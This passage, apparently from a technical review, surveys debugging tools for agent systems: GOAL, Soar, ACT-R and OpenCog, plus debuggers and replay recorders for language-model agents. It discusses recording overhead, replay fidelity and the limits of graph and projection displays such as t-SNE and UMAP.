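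Koeman and colleagues also worked out a diagram for Jason, another agent language, but did not implement it. Jason needs more cycle-based breakpoints because it has separate procedures for selecting an event, a plan and an intention (a plan in progress). It may also resume an intention that it selected many cycles earlier, so a programmer who steps forward from one plan can end up in the middle of another. To address this, the researchers suggest displaying the agent's stack of intentions.

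### What 94 pairs of students reported

More than 200 first-year computer science students at Delft University of Technology used the GOAL debugger for six weeks. Working in pairs, they programmed a team of simulated robots to gather blocks, and 94 pairs then filled in a questionnaire. On average, they reported programming for 11.1 hours, spending 34.5% of that time on debugging and testing and 25.6% in the debugger. These are underestimates, because the students chose from ranges and Koeman and colleagues used the lower end of each range.

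The students, who were beginners, ranked six features of the debugger, giving 6 points to the most useful. Stepping averaged 4.3, inspection of the agent's state 4.1, and logging 3.7. Breakpoints and the interactive console each averaged 3.0, and watch expressions, which display a chosen value as it changes, averaged 2.8. The students rated source-level debugging 3.2 out of 5 for finding faults. Koeman and colleagues conclude that agent programmers prefer a source-level debugger to a purely cycle-based one, but the questionnaire did not include a comparison of the two.

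The students said that, of six aspects of agent programming, having multiple agents made debugging hardest. Several complained that using the debugger changed what happened. One pair wrote that after they paused an agent, "the others would just continue to gather blocks". Another found it very hard to tell what had gone wrong in the agents' teamwork, because the other agents carried on when one hit a breakpoint.

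Programmers call this the probe effect, where "probe" means any measuring tool, not a model trained on neural activations. Suppose two robots collide because both go for the last block at the same moment. A programmer who suspects the second robot puts a breakpoint on the rule that sends it to the block. While the second robot is paused, the first takes the block and leaves. When the second robot resumes, it detects that the block is gone and picks another task, so the collision the programmer wanted to investigate doesn't happen.

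Pausing the environment too would prevent this, if it can be paused. Soar's debugger has a command for the reverse, running the agent while the environment stands still, but the environment's programmer has to support it. Neither is possible with a robot in the field or someone else's website, so in these cases the developer needs a recording that interferes as little as possible.

### Four levels of recording

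How much a recording interferes depends largely on how much it stores. In their other 2017 study, Koeman and colleagues compared four levels of recording on a team of four GOAL agents playing the video game Unreal Tournament 3. They ran the team for one minute at a time, ten times at each level and ten times without recording, and counted the decision cycles the agents completed. The game doesn't wait for the agents, so a lower count means recording took time away from their decisions.

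| What the tool stores | Total cycles per minute | Storage per minute | What a developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None | Run the agents again |
| Events: percepts and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB | Re-execute an agent on the same input |
| Events and state changes | 2,974 | 16 MB | Move through the states in both directions |
| Events, state changes and source locations | 2,937 | 21 MB | Also step through the code in both directions |
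| Every state in full | 316 | 1,560 MB | Open any state directly |

Recording events had no measurable effect on speed. Recording changes and source locations reduced the number of cycles the agents completed by about 10%. Nearly all of that reduction came from the changes, since each source location takes up only one integer. Recording full states reduced the number of cycles by 90%. An agent that makes a tenth of its usual decisions in a fast game will play differently, so a full-state recording wouldn't show the behavior the developer wanted to study.

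Debuggers that record whole runs of Java or Smalltalk programs typically slow the programs down by a factor of 2 to 300, according to figures that Koeman and colleagues collected. The figures come from different programs, so they are only roughly comparable. Recording an agent adds less overhead because the recorder has to store only changes to beliefs and goals, not every variable assignment.

### Why stored changes allow stepping backwards

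Let Sₜ be everything in the agent's state before step t, Aₜ the items the step adds, and Dₜ the items it removes. Writing \ for "without", the next state is

Sₜ₊₁ = (Sₜ \ Dₜ) ∪ Aₜ

and the debugger can recover the previous state with

Sₜ = (Sₜ₊₁ \ Aₜ) ∪ Dₜ

The second equation works only if Aₜ and Dₜ contain only actual changes. Suppose the agent already believes that a door is open, and a rule inserts the same belief again. If the recorder stored the instruction "insert", stepping back would delete a belief the agent held before the rule ran. GOAL's recorder therefore computes what each action actually changed, which in this case is nothing. The recorder also has to be part of the interpreter that runs the agent, or it would miss the automatic removal of achieved goals.

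The recorder stores source locations as well as state changes, because several paths through the code can produce the same state. The state changes alone don't show which path the agent took.

With events alone, the developer can only go back by restarting the agent and feeding it the recorded percepts and messages up to the desired point. For a one-minute run, re-executing to the end took about 2.5 seconds, while undoing all the stored changes took 0.5 seconds. More importantly, the re-executed agent may behave differently. If two rules match and GOAL picks one at random, it may not pick the same one again. The agent could then turn left where it originally turned right, while the recorded percepts still describe what was on the right.

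In principle, the recorder could also log every random choice. Koeman and colleagues consider this generally impossible for GOAL, because it does not control the choices made inside the embedded language that stores the agent's knowledge, usually Prolog. Stored changes avoid the problem because nothing has to run again, but they only show what the agent did. To find out what it would have done with a different belief, the developer has to change the belief and let the agent run on from there, and chance may also affect the result.

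### When the trace takes longer than the agent

The GOAL recorder writes to a file in the background. Displaying a trace during the run can slow it much more. In old timings from Soar's documentation, an agent solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in the debugger supplied with Soar 8.5.2 took 1.25 seconds to make 100 decisions at trace level 1, which lists the operators. At level 5, which adds details such as rule firings and changes to working memory, it took 59.68 seconds. The agent made the same number of decisions, so nearly all of the extra time was spent producing and displaying the trace.

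In the debugger that came with Soar 8.6, the same test took 0.73 seconds at level 1 and 2.14 seconds at level 5. A view that kept the details collapsed reduced the level 5 time to 1.51 seconds. These timings are too old to indicate how fast current versions run, but they show that the level of detail can account for most of the running time, and that the added time depends heavily on how the debugger handles the text. A developer whose agent misses a deadline only when a detailed trace is on screen should suspect the trace first.

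### Editing and rerunning a team of language-model agents

In a language-model agent, the natural places for breakpoints are the messages into and out of the model. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a debugger for teams of agents that communicate through messages. Developers interviewed at Microsoft for the paper had to restart a whole team of agents from the beginning to test any change, and the original error didn't always recur.

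AGDebugger saves the state of every agent in a team before the team processes each message. Developers can return to any earlier message, edit it if they want, and let the team continue from there in a new branch, while the original branch remains available for comparison. They can also pause the team, send new messages, or change an agent's model and instructions.

AGDebugger saves only an approximate state. For an agent that browses the web, it stores the page's address and scroll position, but not the state of the page's scripts or anything on the website's server. Epperson and colleagues call this "good enough" because the agent looks at the page again before it continues.

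AGDebugger was tested on two questions that a team of five agents consistently got wrong. One was how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 season, on which the team had exchanged 71 messages. Eight people each had 30 minutes to edit the messages of one failed run and steer the team to the right answer, and two succeeded. The eight participants made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row. Participants rated the ability to go back and edit messages 4.9 out of 5 on average, the highest rating of any feature.

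Both successful participants had edited early messages. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit may have little effect because the model still receives all the earlier text, though two successes are too few to establish this. In a separate part of the study, six people looked for errors both with AGDebugger and with a version without resetting, and they described the errors equally well in both conditions. Resetting may therefore be more useful for testing an explanation than for finding one.

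One rerun is a weak test, however. Suppose the team has a 20% chance of succeeding when rerun from a certain message, even without an edit. In five reruns, it would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who made a different useless edit before each rerun would probably credit a success to the edit that preceded it. The developer should rerun both the edited and the unedited message several times. This takes many reruns when there are many messages to test, so Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, train a program to choose which ones to test.

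### Pausing a coding agent with AgentStepper

AgentStepper (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger for agents that write and repair software. It can pause the agent before and after each model call and tool call. At these points, the developer can change the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or the tool's result before the agent continues. These changes help the developer distinguish the model's faults from faults in the code around it. If the developer replaces a bad reply with a correct one and the agent still calls the wrong tool, the code that interprets replies is faulty.

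Hutter and Pradel connected AgentStepper to three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each. They needed few changes because these agents send all their model calls through one or two central functions. AgentStepper also saves the agent's files after every tool call, so the developer can see what each call changed.

In a user study of AgentStepper, six people used the tool and six read the ordinary logs. Median scores on a test of how well they understood a run were 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the logs. The difference was larger for identifying a bug in an agent's code, where participants with AgentStepper succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for those with logs. The AgentStepper group also reported less frustration, at 2.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4.

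The saved files helped with one bug in which an agent called a tool to edit some code, and the tool reported success without changing anything. The call looked successful in the log, but participants using AgentStepper could see that the files had not changed.

The sample is small, though. For each bug, three of five participants succeeded with AgentStepper and one of six with logs, and a gap at least that large in AgentStepper's favour would arise by chance about one time in five. All participants examined runs that had already finished, so the study is evidence for AgentStepper's way of recording and presenting a run, but it did not test whether live editing helps.

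### What a faithful replay needs

A developer can reproduce a language-model agent's run by feeding the agent the model's recorded replies. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) writes in *NovaFabric*, a report on a recorder for AI agents, that a new call to a model on another company's servers is "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

| What can vary | What to save | What may still be out of reach |
|---|---|---|
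| Model | Exact version, full prompt, tool descriptions, full reply | A hosted model that the provider has changed or withdrawn |
| Sampling | Temperature, seed and other settings as sent | Rounding differences on the provider's servers |
| Tools | Name, arguments, result, errors and retries of each call | The answer to a call the agent didn't make in the original run |
| Outside state | Files, database contents, times that the agent read | Other people's servers, sent emails, completed payments |
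| Order of events | A sequence number for every call and message | Timing inside services that the developer doesn't control |

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model pick its most probable token at every step, which should remove the randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains why replies from hosted models still vary. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. That order can change with the number of requests a server is processing at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text may differ.

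Shah found that runs on a local model replayed exactly when the seed was fixed and requests were sent one at a time. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, warns that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee exact replay, even on a local machine. It is safest to test the particular setup by running the same prompt many times.

In Khatchadourian's data, repeated runs often reached the same decision through different steps. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, handled 50 simulated data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times for 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. A developer who compared only the decisions would miss such differences. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only the first also called the tool that refers a problem to a human.

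In the same study, the logs for the Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, but the program had never sent a temperature, so the provider's default applied. A recorder should therefore capture the request the program sends, as NovaFabric does, and not the settings the program was supposed to use.

When a developer replays a run with a changed agent, the agent may make a tool call that has no recorded result. NovaFabric stops with an error as soon as a replay that uses recorded results departs from the original run. A replay could instead call the real tool, but that may return newer data or repeat an action such as a payment.

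Some state outside the agent can be saved and restored. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent go back to an earlier step and try again. At each model call, the system saves the agent's context and the changes to its workspace files. When the agent goes back, the system restores both together and reuses the earlier replies and tool results from the log, so no earlier action happens twice. It can't undo network requests or changes in outside services, so a developer who wants to rerun an agent that sends emails needs a simulated mail server.

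### Replaying one part and running the rest

Developers can also use a recording to test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision that the developer marks. On replay, the developer chooses which of these run with new code and which return their recorded output.

In one example, a customer asks for a trade of about $1,000, and the agent misreads the amount as a number of shares. It sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the trading tool and replays the run. The first model call returns its recorded reply, so the tool receives the same mistaken order, but the new code runs and blocks it. If every step returned its recorded output, the tool's code would never run, and the test would give the same result with or without the limit.

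Chawla and Koul tested this on six small agents and on 192 versions of the repaired tools with deliberate errors. Every version that let the original unsafe action through failed the test. But 110 of the 192 could not have failed, because their errors made no difference on the recorded input. Replaying an incident tests a repair only against that incident. The six agents also used simulated models, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method handles a real model's variation.

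Hidden channels, such as a tool that reads the clock or a database, spoil Chronicle's replays just as they spoil the rerun of a single module. Chronicle raises an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't detect a change in the order of steps if each step occurs as many times as before.

### Choosing a level of recording and testing for disturbance

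A sensible rule is to record the least data needed to reconstruct the states a developer needs, without rerunning anything that could turn out differently. Events are enough for a deterministic agent whose inputs all pass through known interfaces. If the agent makes random choices, or the recorder can't capture some of its inputs, the recorder should store state changes. Source locations are worth adding whenever a developer will step through the code, since recording them used only about 1% more of the GOAL agents' cycles. It is best to store full states only at the start of the run and at occasional checkpoints, so the debugger can start from one of them and apply the changes.

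Recording a language-model agent's complete prompts and replies usually adds relatively little time because the model is much slower than the recorder. Chronicle took 23 microseconds to record a step. Chawla and Koul also timed a small model on a laptop. Its calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within the normal variation between calls. Storage and privacy are more likely to limit what a developer can keep.

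At any level, the developer should check that the tool doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Koeman and colleagues checked their recorder on student programs for the block-gathering robots, 84 with a single agent and 42 with three. They ran each program 100 times without recording to collect its failures, then counted how many more runs it took for all of these failures to recur, with recording off and with recording on.

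The single-agent programs failed in the same way on every run. The three-agent programs needed 11 runs on average, and a few needed as many as 300. With recording on, all the original failures reappeared, no new ones appeared, and the number of runs needed did not differ significantly (p = 0.43).

This is good evidence that the recorder doesn't hide failures in that setting, but the test has gaps. Koeman and colleagues excluded failures caused by a time limit, the kind a slower agent would be most likely to produce. The block-gathering world also changes more slowly than the video game in which the agent lost 10% of its cycles to recording. And the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that recording has no effect.

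A developer can adapt the test by running the agent on the same tasks with and without the tool and comparing how often each failure occurs. If a failure occurs in one run out of ten, the developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reliably detecting that the tool has doubled that rate to one in five takes about 200 runs in each condition. When that many runs are impractical, the developer can instead compare data that every run produces, such as the time per step, the number of steps and the order of tool calls.

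The runs without the tool should use the agent as it was before anyone installed the tool, because installation can change the agent's surroundings. To connect AgentStepper to one repair agent, for example, Hutter and Pradel had to give the agent's isolated container access to the host computer's network. If the developer only switches recording off, such a change will remain and affect both sets of runs, so comparing them won't reveal its effect.

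## Displaying memory, activity and message flow

A recording of a run is usually too long to read, so a display leaves most of it out. The display helps only if it keeps the part that reveals the fault. That part depends on whether the developer wants to know what is in memory now, what happened when, what depends on what, or how two runs differ.

### What is in memory now

Soar's *visualize* command can draw the agent's working, semantic and episodic memories as graphs. According to the command's documentation, the developer names the memory to draw. For working or semantic memory, the developer can also give an identifier to start from, such as one block in the tower-building task, and the number of levels of links to follow from it. For episodic memory, the developer gives the number of an episode and sees what the agent stored at that moment. By default, each identifier is a box that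 lists its attributes, with arrows to other identifiers. The command can also draw how Soar learned a rule.

The default picture leaves out elements that the architecture creates, including the links to input, output and the long-term memories. Commands to the motor module are attached to one of these links, so displaying them helps a developer look for a command that never reached the motors. The default picture also shows links between states as plain text, which makes a substate look unconnected to the decision that caused it.

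Some memories are too large to draw. OpenCog, an open-source AI project, stores knowledge in a graph called the AtomSpace, whose nodes and links are known as Atoms. In *Tulip visualization of NM Atoms*, a message to the project's developers, Pitt (2008) liked one viewer but found it could display only a few hundred nodes. In the same discussion, Linas Vepstas reported that another program drew about 1,000 nodes well, but with 10,000 it had finished 7% of the layout after several hours.

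The usual method for drawing such graphs, force-directed layout, treats links as springs and makes all nodes repel each other. The simplest version calculates a force for every pair of nodes, which means about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 nodes and 50 million for 10,000. Computers and layout methods have improved since 2008, but 10,000 labels are still too many to read on one screen.

OpenCog's developers responded with filters and neighbourhood views. In October 2017 they made AtomSpace Explorer their preferred viewer and moved all the earlier ones to an "Obsolete" folder, according to OpenCog's *external tools* page. The readme for *AtomSpace Explorer* (2017) calls filtering "crucial" when there are millions of Atoms. Double-clicking a node shows only that node and two levels of neighbours. The Python package mevis offers finer control. Developers can select Atoms by name, type or any test written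 in Python, then extend the selection by a chosen number of levels, according to its *Advanced usage* page.

Neighbourhoods grow quickly. If every node has 10 links and no paths rejoin, two levels contain 101 nodes, three contain 911 and four contain 8,201. The choice of starting point is therefore important. A filter that the developer chose before the failure may exclude the false Atom that caused it, and the picture will then look correct. It is safer to start from an Atom that the agent used in its wrong action and expand from there.

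### What happened when

The simplest display of activity has one row for each category of event and a mark for each occurrence. CaDaDis draws its timelines this way. Tor and colleagues tried CaDaDis on the demonstration models supplied with Soar. A model that measures water with jugs used four operators in varied combinations, with no clear cycle. The model for the 8-puzzle, in which eight tiles slide around a three-by-three board, alternated between evaluating its options and moving a tile. The Tower of Hanoi model had only one operator, so every mark fell in the same row. The plot would have looked the same if the model had just moved one disk back and forth.

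Tor and colleagues then returned to the 8-puzzle and plotted a different variable, the number on each tile that moved. They added one Soar rule and a short function to send these numbers to CaDaDis, and started the model from a position where it could not reach the goal. The plot had a row for each tile and showed the model repeating a cycle of moves. A plot of the operators would probably have shown the same alternation as in a run that could succeed.

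Such a plot applies a function g to each event and draws the result, so two events with the same value of g look identical. If g is too coarse, as with the single operator in the Tower of Hanoi, all the events look the same. If it is too fine, for example because it includes the time, every event gets its own row. A developer should therefore work out what would differ between a correct run and the suspected failure, then plot that.

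To find a loop, the developer could number each new board position and plot those numbers instead of the tile numbers. This plot would show exactly when the model revisits a position, whereas the tile numbers can start repeating before the board does. For example, if three tiles circle around a two-by-two corner of the board, they move in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, so the tile plot repeats after three moves, but the board returns to its original position only after twelve.

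The order of the rows also affects what a viewer sees. CaDaDis sorts them by first use unless the user rearranges them. In its plot of an ACT-R model that repeatedly subtracts 7, a downward spike marks a borrow from the hundreds column. Moving that row to the top would turn the spike upwards without any change in the model. CaDaDis can also draw a timeline in which the width of each box represents duration. At the time, it assumed that every Soar event took 50 milliseconds, so the timeline couldn't reveal a timing fault in a Soar model.

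Sharaf, Abdennadher and colleagues animate ACT-R's modules in *Animating Cognitive Models and Architectures*. Each module and buffer is a rectangle, and a circle beside each buffer is green when the buffer is free, red when it is busy and magenta after an error. The animation also shows the chunk in each buffer and the queue of scheduled events. When the counting model's first rule fires, the queue shows a request for the fact about 2, which would be missing from a display of the buffers alone. The retrieval buffer's circle turns red, and when the fact arrives, the circle turns green and the chunk's name appears.

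Clicking on the declarative module opens a graph of the stored facts. One stored fact, that 4 comes after 3, has a link labelled "first" to 3 and one labelled "second" to 4. If the modeler had mistyped this fact, as in the earlier example, the "second" link would lead to 5, and the developer could find the fault without running the model.

The animation works with a version of ACT-R written in Constraint Handling Rules, a rule-based programming language. It does not yet include chunk activation, a measure of how retrievable a chunk is, so a developer can see that a retrieval failed but not whether the chunk narrowly missed the threshold.

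Quantities like this are easier to follow in a chart. MindViewer provides various charts for agents built with the Cognitive Systems Toolkit (CST), a Java toolkit that supplies a basic core for building many different architectures (CST, *Tutorials*). *Visualization Tools for Monitoring and Debugging a Cognitive Architecture using CST* (Marques, Coletta and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates MindViewer on a simulated robot whose task is inspired by the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people learn from wins and losses which decks of cards to avoid. Suppose an agent in such a task keeps choosing a bad deck. If a chart shows that its estimate of the deck's value has fallen, the agent has learned from its losses, and the fault is probably in how it chooses. If the estimate has stayed high, the developer should look at the learning first.

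### What depends on what

An arrow or line between two items can have several meanings, and a viewer may assume the wrong one, as with CaDaDis's default lines. Alar displays ConceptNet, a knowledge base of everyday facts, and uses lines to show similarity.

*Visualizing Inference* describes how Alar displays the assertions stored in ConceptNet and those an inference program derives from them. The program puts the assertions in a large table and compresses it to a few dimensions. With fewer dimensions, more differences between concepts disappear, so the program infers more assertions, including more false ones. Alar draws each assertion as a dot, black if it was in ConceptNet and green if the program inferred it. Larger dots indicate assertions the program rates as more likely to be true. The user can change the number of dimensions with a slider and watch the dots grow or shrink.

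In one example, the program inferred that a cup is a drink. Expanding the graph revealed a similar false assertion in the knowledge base, that a glass is a drink, from which the program had inferred the one about cups. Similar assertions don't necessarily depend on each other, so Alar's developers tested whether similarity is a good guide to dependence. When they removed the 40 assertions most related to "cup is a drink" and reran the inference, the program's rating of that assertion's truth fell by 78%. This is good evidence that the display led to the right part of the knowledge base in this case. But they tested only one assertion and did not compare the result with removing 40 assertions chosen in a simpler way, such as by whether they mention cups.

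Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present *TraceView* as a tool for examining language-model agents that repair software. It divides each step of a run into a thought, an action and a result. The user labels the relations between them, so the lines in the display represent a person's judgement. Suppose a test fails and the agent's next thought uses the error message to plan a fix. The user would label the link from the result to the thought "informative". If the agent drew the wrong conclusion from the message, the label would be "misinterpretation", and if it ignored the message, "no influence".

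TraceView then draws the run as a graph. A developer can hide everything except, say, repetitions, and click on a node to read the original text. Labelling takes a lot of work. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project whose researchers spent months labelling 14,000 pairs from 120 runs. The labels also depend on what the agent wrote. A result may affect a later action even if the agent's text never mentions it, so "no influence" is a hypothesis the developer could test by changing the result and rerunning the agent.

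### How runs differ

A language-model agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Comparing the two runs step by step rarely works, because the agent may find a share price in three steps in one run and nine in the other. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead aligns runs by milestones, called information nodes. A milestone is a piece of information that agents need before they can move on, such as a share price or an exchange rate, however they obtain it.

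InconLens is for teams of agents in which one, the orchestrator, directs the others. It converts each of the orchestrator's messages into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and starts a new segment wherever two consecutive messages differ by more than a set amount. A language model summarizes the segments to propose milestones, which the developer can edit, merge or split. The display shows all the runs as bands that flow from one milestone to the next. Green bands represent success, red ones failure, and orange ones failure followed by recovery. A wider band means more runs took that path. The developer can open any band to see the agents' actions, and then the original log.

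In a case study, a developer examined five runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and execute code. None of the runs completed the task, which was to rebalance an investment portfolio. In some runs, the web agent kept visiting the same sites without raising an error. In others, the agents switched to writing a script to fetch the prices and got further. The developer found in the logs that the websites had blocked the web agent with tests meant to keep out bots, and suggested that the orchestrator detect repeated visits and change strategy sooner.

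A single log could have revealed the blocked visits, but the comparison also showed that a different strategy worked. However, a language model labels whether each run reached a milestone, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can be wrong. The width of a band is weak evidence when there are few runs. If two of five runs fail at a milestone, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 5% to 85%.

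Agents can be compared only if the rows or milestones mean the same thing for each. Tor and colleagues plotted two agents that play a tank game, one written in Soar and one in Jess. Both agents waited for an enemy and then attacked, and the researchers concluded from the plots that the Jess agent was simpler. But the Soar plot showed operators and the Jess plot showed rules, so part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted.

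### Two-dimensional pictures of neural activations

A module that contains a neural network may have thousands of activations at each step. To display them, researchers often project them onto two dimensions, so that each step becomes a point. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions in which the data vary most. Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. If activations from successful and failed steps form two clusters, the plot alone does not show that the network represents the two situations very differently.

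Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show why for t-SNE. The method starts by turning the distance dᵢⱼ between points i and j into a probability that i would pick j as its neighbour:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and the sum covers all points except i. The method then arranges the points on the plot so that a similar calculation there gives similar probabilities. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term in the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels out, so the probabilities and the plot stay the same.

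The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, is (b − a)/b when b is larger than a, where a is the average distance to points in the same group and b is the average distance to points in the other group. If two groups have squared distances of 1 within each group and 9 between them, the score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same two clusters. The groups are still real, in that each point's nearest neighbours are the same as before, but the gap on the plot doesn't indicate how far apart they are. Bergam and colleagues note that ignoring such a constant may also be useful, because it can filter out noise.

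Projections can also show patterns that aren't in the data. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), Nylund, Correll and Padilla applied UMAP to points from a single round cloud with no clusters. The plot had dense and sparse patches, and combining 1,000 runs gave almost the same picture as one run. On another dataset, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. Comparing runs can therefore reveal suspect patterns, but it may miss false ones that stay the same. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* warns that these methods can also suggest trajectories that don't exist, which matters when developers draw an architecture's run as a path.

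Real clusters can disappear too. Bergam and colleagues took two groups totalling 400 points in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the average of the others. It became the nearest neighbour of most points, and the two clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot, though PCA still showed them. They chose the point deliberately, so ordinary data may rarely cause this. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but adding several could change the shape of its clusters. t-SNE can also lose the structure within a cluster. In an example from *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026), it separated two groups of points on a sphere but scrambled the arrangement inside each.

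Outliers are another problem, since an unusual internal state may be what a developer is looking for. Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE tends to draw distant outliers among the other points, while PCA mostly keeps them apart. UMAP can have the opposite problem to t-SNE. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that in some UMAP plots of activations from the language model LLaMa, a few stray points squeezed all the others into a small area.

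Researchers sometimes check a projection with a trustworthiness score, which measures whether points that are neighbours on the plot were also neighbours in the original data. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of how language models do arithmetic, reports scores of 0.86 for PCA, 0.99 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP. These scores are high, but they concern only neighbours. In the example with the added constant, the plot and the order of each point's neighbours stay the same, and so does the score, even though the separation has almost disappeared.

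A developer who sees clusters can check them in four ways:

1. Calculate the separation in the original activations, using labels that don't come from the plot, such as success and failure. Compare it with the separation after shuffling the labels.
2. Repeat the projection with different random seeds, then with slightly altered data. Nylund and colleagues found that adding 1% or 5% noise reduced false patterns with little effect on quality.
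3. Apply the same method to random data that has the same average and spread but no clusters.
4. Compare each point's neighbours on the plot with its original neighbours. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents a tool that does this for data from biology and flags unreliable points.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defend these methods in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They agree that the plots don't preserve distances, but show that plots of single-cell data can preserve neighbourhoods and known classes well enough to be informative. For debugging, it seems reasonable to use a projection to decide what to investigate, then calculate the answer from the original activations.

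### Feeling of understanding and success in finding faults

A display may make people feel that they understand an agent better without making them better at finding its faults. Tor and colleagues wrote only that people who saw earlier displays "at least thought they understood the models more". They did not run a user study of CaDaDis, and neither did Sharaf and colleagues for the ACT-R animation. Sharaf and colleagues cite a review of 24 experiments, which concluded that visualizations help people learn about algorithms, but learning how an algorithm works is a different task from finding a fault in an agent.

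Alar's developers compared their display with text. They showed five experienced computer users, none of them AI experts, an obviously false assertion and gave them 10 minutes to find others that might have led to it. Each person did this once with Alar and once with a spreadsheet of all the original assertions, in random order. All five preferred Alar, and they rated it higher for ease of use, finding the facts they needed, confidence in their answers and enjoyment.

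However, the participants judged for themselves whether their answers were useful, and nobody scored the answers. *Visualizing Inference* reports p-values of 0.01 or less, but these are hard to accept with only five participants. Each person used both tools, so an exact two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06 even if all five had favoured Alar.

| Display | Participants | Opinions and workload | Success in finding faults |
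|---|---|---|---|
| Alar | 5, each also using a spreadsheet | Ease, confidence, enjoyment, preference | Participants' own judgement |
| InconLens | 5, with no other tool for comparison | Workload questionnaire and interviews | Not measured |
| TraceView | 5, with no other tool for comparison | Ratings of clarity and usefulness | Not measured |
| AgentStepper | 12, half with the tool and half with logs | Workload, including frustration | 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 with logs |

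In the InconLens study, participants reported low workload, with an average of 2.2 out of 7 for frustration. They also said the tool saved time, but Yan and colleagues did not time them using ordinary logs. In the TraceView survey, all five participants rated the tool 4 or 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs, but at least one gave the lowest possible score when asked whether the graph could be interpreted without guessing.

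In the AgentStepper study, participants who used the tool were much less frustrated than those who read logs, but they understood the run hardly any better.

Researchers could test a display better by planting known faults in an agent, asking people to diagnose them using either the display or logs, and checking their answers against the true causes. If 40% of attempts succeed with logs and 70% with the display, a study needs about 42 independent attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also ask participants how confident they are, since a display that makes people more confident in wrong answers could do more harm than a confusing log.

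## Finding out why a decision was made

An architecture can store the reasons for a decision as it runs by linking each result to the rules and memory elements that produced it. The code that carries out a step also records it, so this dependency record shows what the step actually used. An account that a person, a program or the agent itself composes afterwards can be plausible but wrong.

According to Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, whenever a rule matches, Soar records the elements that matched the rule's conditions, the elements the rule created, and links to the earlier firings that created the matched elements. A tool can follow these links backwards from any result.

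### Questions a rule-based architecture can answer

A developer who finds an unexpected element in Soar's working memory can use the *preferences* command to find out which rule put it there. In an example from Marinier's *Debugging guidance*, the developer runs the command on an attribute called "upper-disk" in a Tower of Hanoi agent. The command lists the values 5, 4 and 1 and the name of the rule that created them.

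Without arguments, the command lists the proposed operators, their preferences and the probability that Soar will select each one. If the developer also asks for the names of the rules, the output shows why Soar chose one operator over another, for example because a rule rejected the other one.

Sometimes a decision depends partly on chance. Suppose two ACT-R rules match, with utilities of 5 and 4, and the noise parameter t is 0.5. By the formula given earlier, the rule with the lower utility fires about 12% of the time. When it does, a tool can report both utilities and the odds, but the rule was selected because of random noise.

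When an ACT-R rule doesn't fire as expected, the *whynot* command identifies the condition that failed to match. The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* includes a model that decides whether a canary is a bird. Its first rule marks the judgment as "pending" and requests the canary's category, and a second rule answers "yes" if the judgment is pending and the retrieved category is "bird". If the modeler misspells "pending" as "pneding" in the second rule, the model retrieves the right fact and then stops without an answer. Running *whynot* on that rule would identify the judgment slot as the mismatch. ACT-R also prints a warning about the unfamiliar word when it loads the model, so a modeler who notices it may not need the command.

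Recent versions of the tool report only the first mismatch, so the modeler may have to correct it and ask again. If the rule matches, the tool shows the match, and the modeler should look at the utilities.

Soar's *matches* command counts the partial matches at each condition of a rule. In the Tower of Hanoi agent, for example, one rule looks for disks with nothing on top of them. Eleven disks satisfy its first conditions, and three remain after the condition that rules out covered disks. Marinier uses these counts to find slow rules, but a developer can also use them to find out why a rule has no complete matches, by looking for the condition where the count falls to zero.

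These commands describe the current state, so the developer has to stop the agent at the right moment. In Soar, a rule can stop the agent as one of its actions, but by then that rule and any others firing in parallel have already changed working memory. Marinier recommends a breakpoint that stops the agent just before the rule fires. To investigate preferences, the developer should stop the agent before the decision phase.

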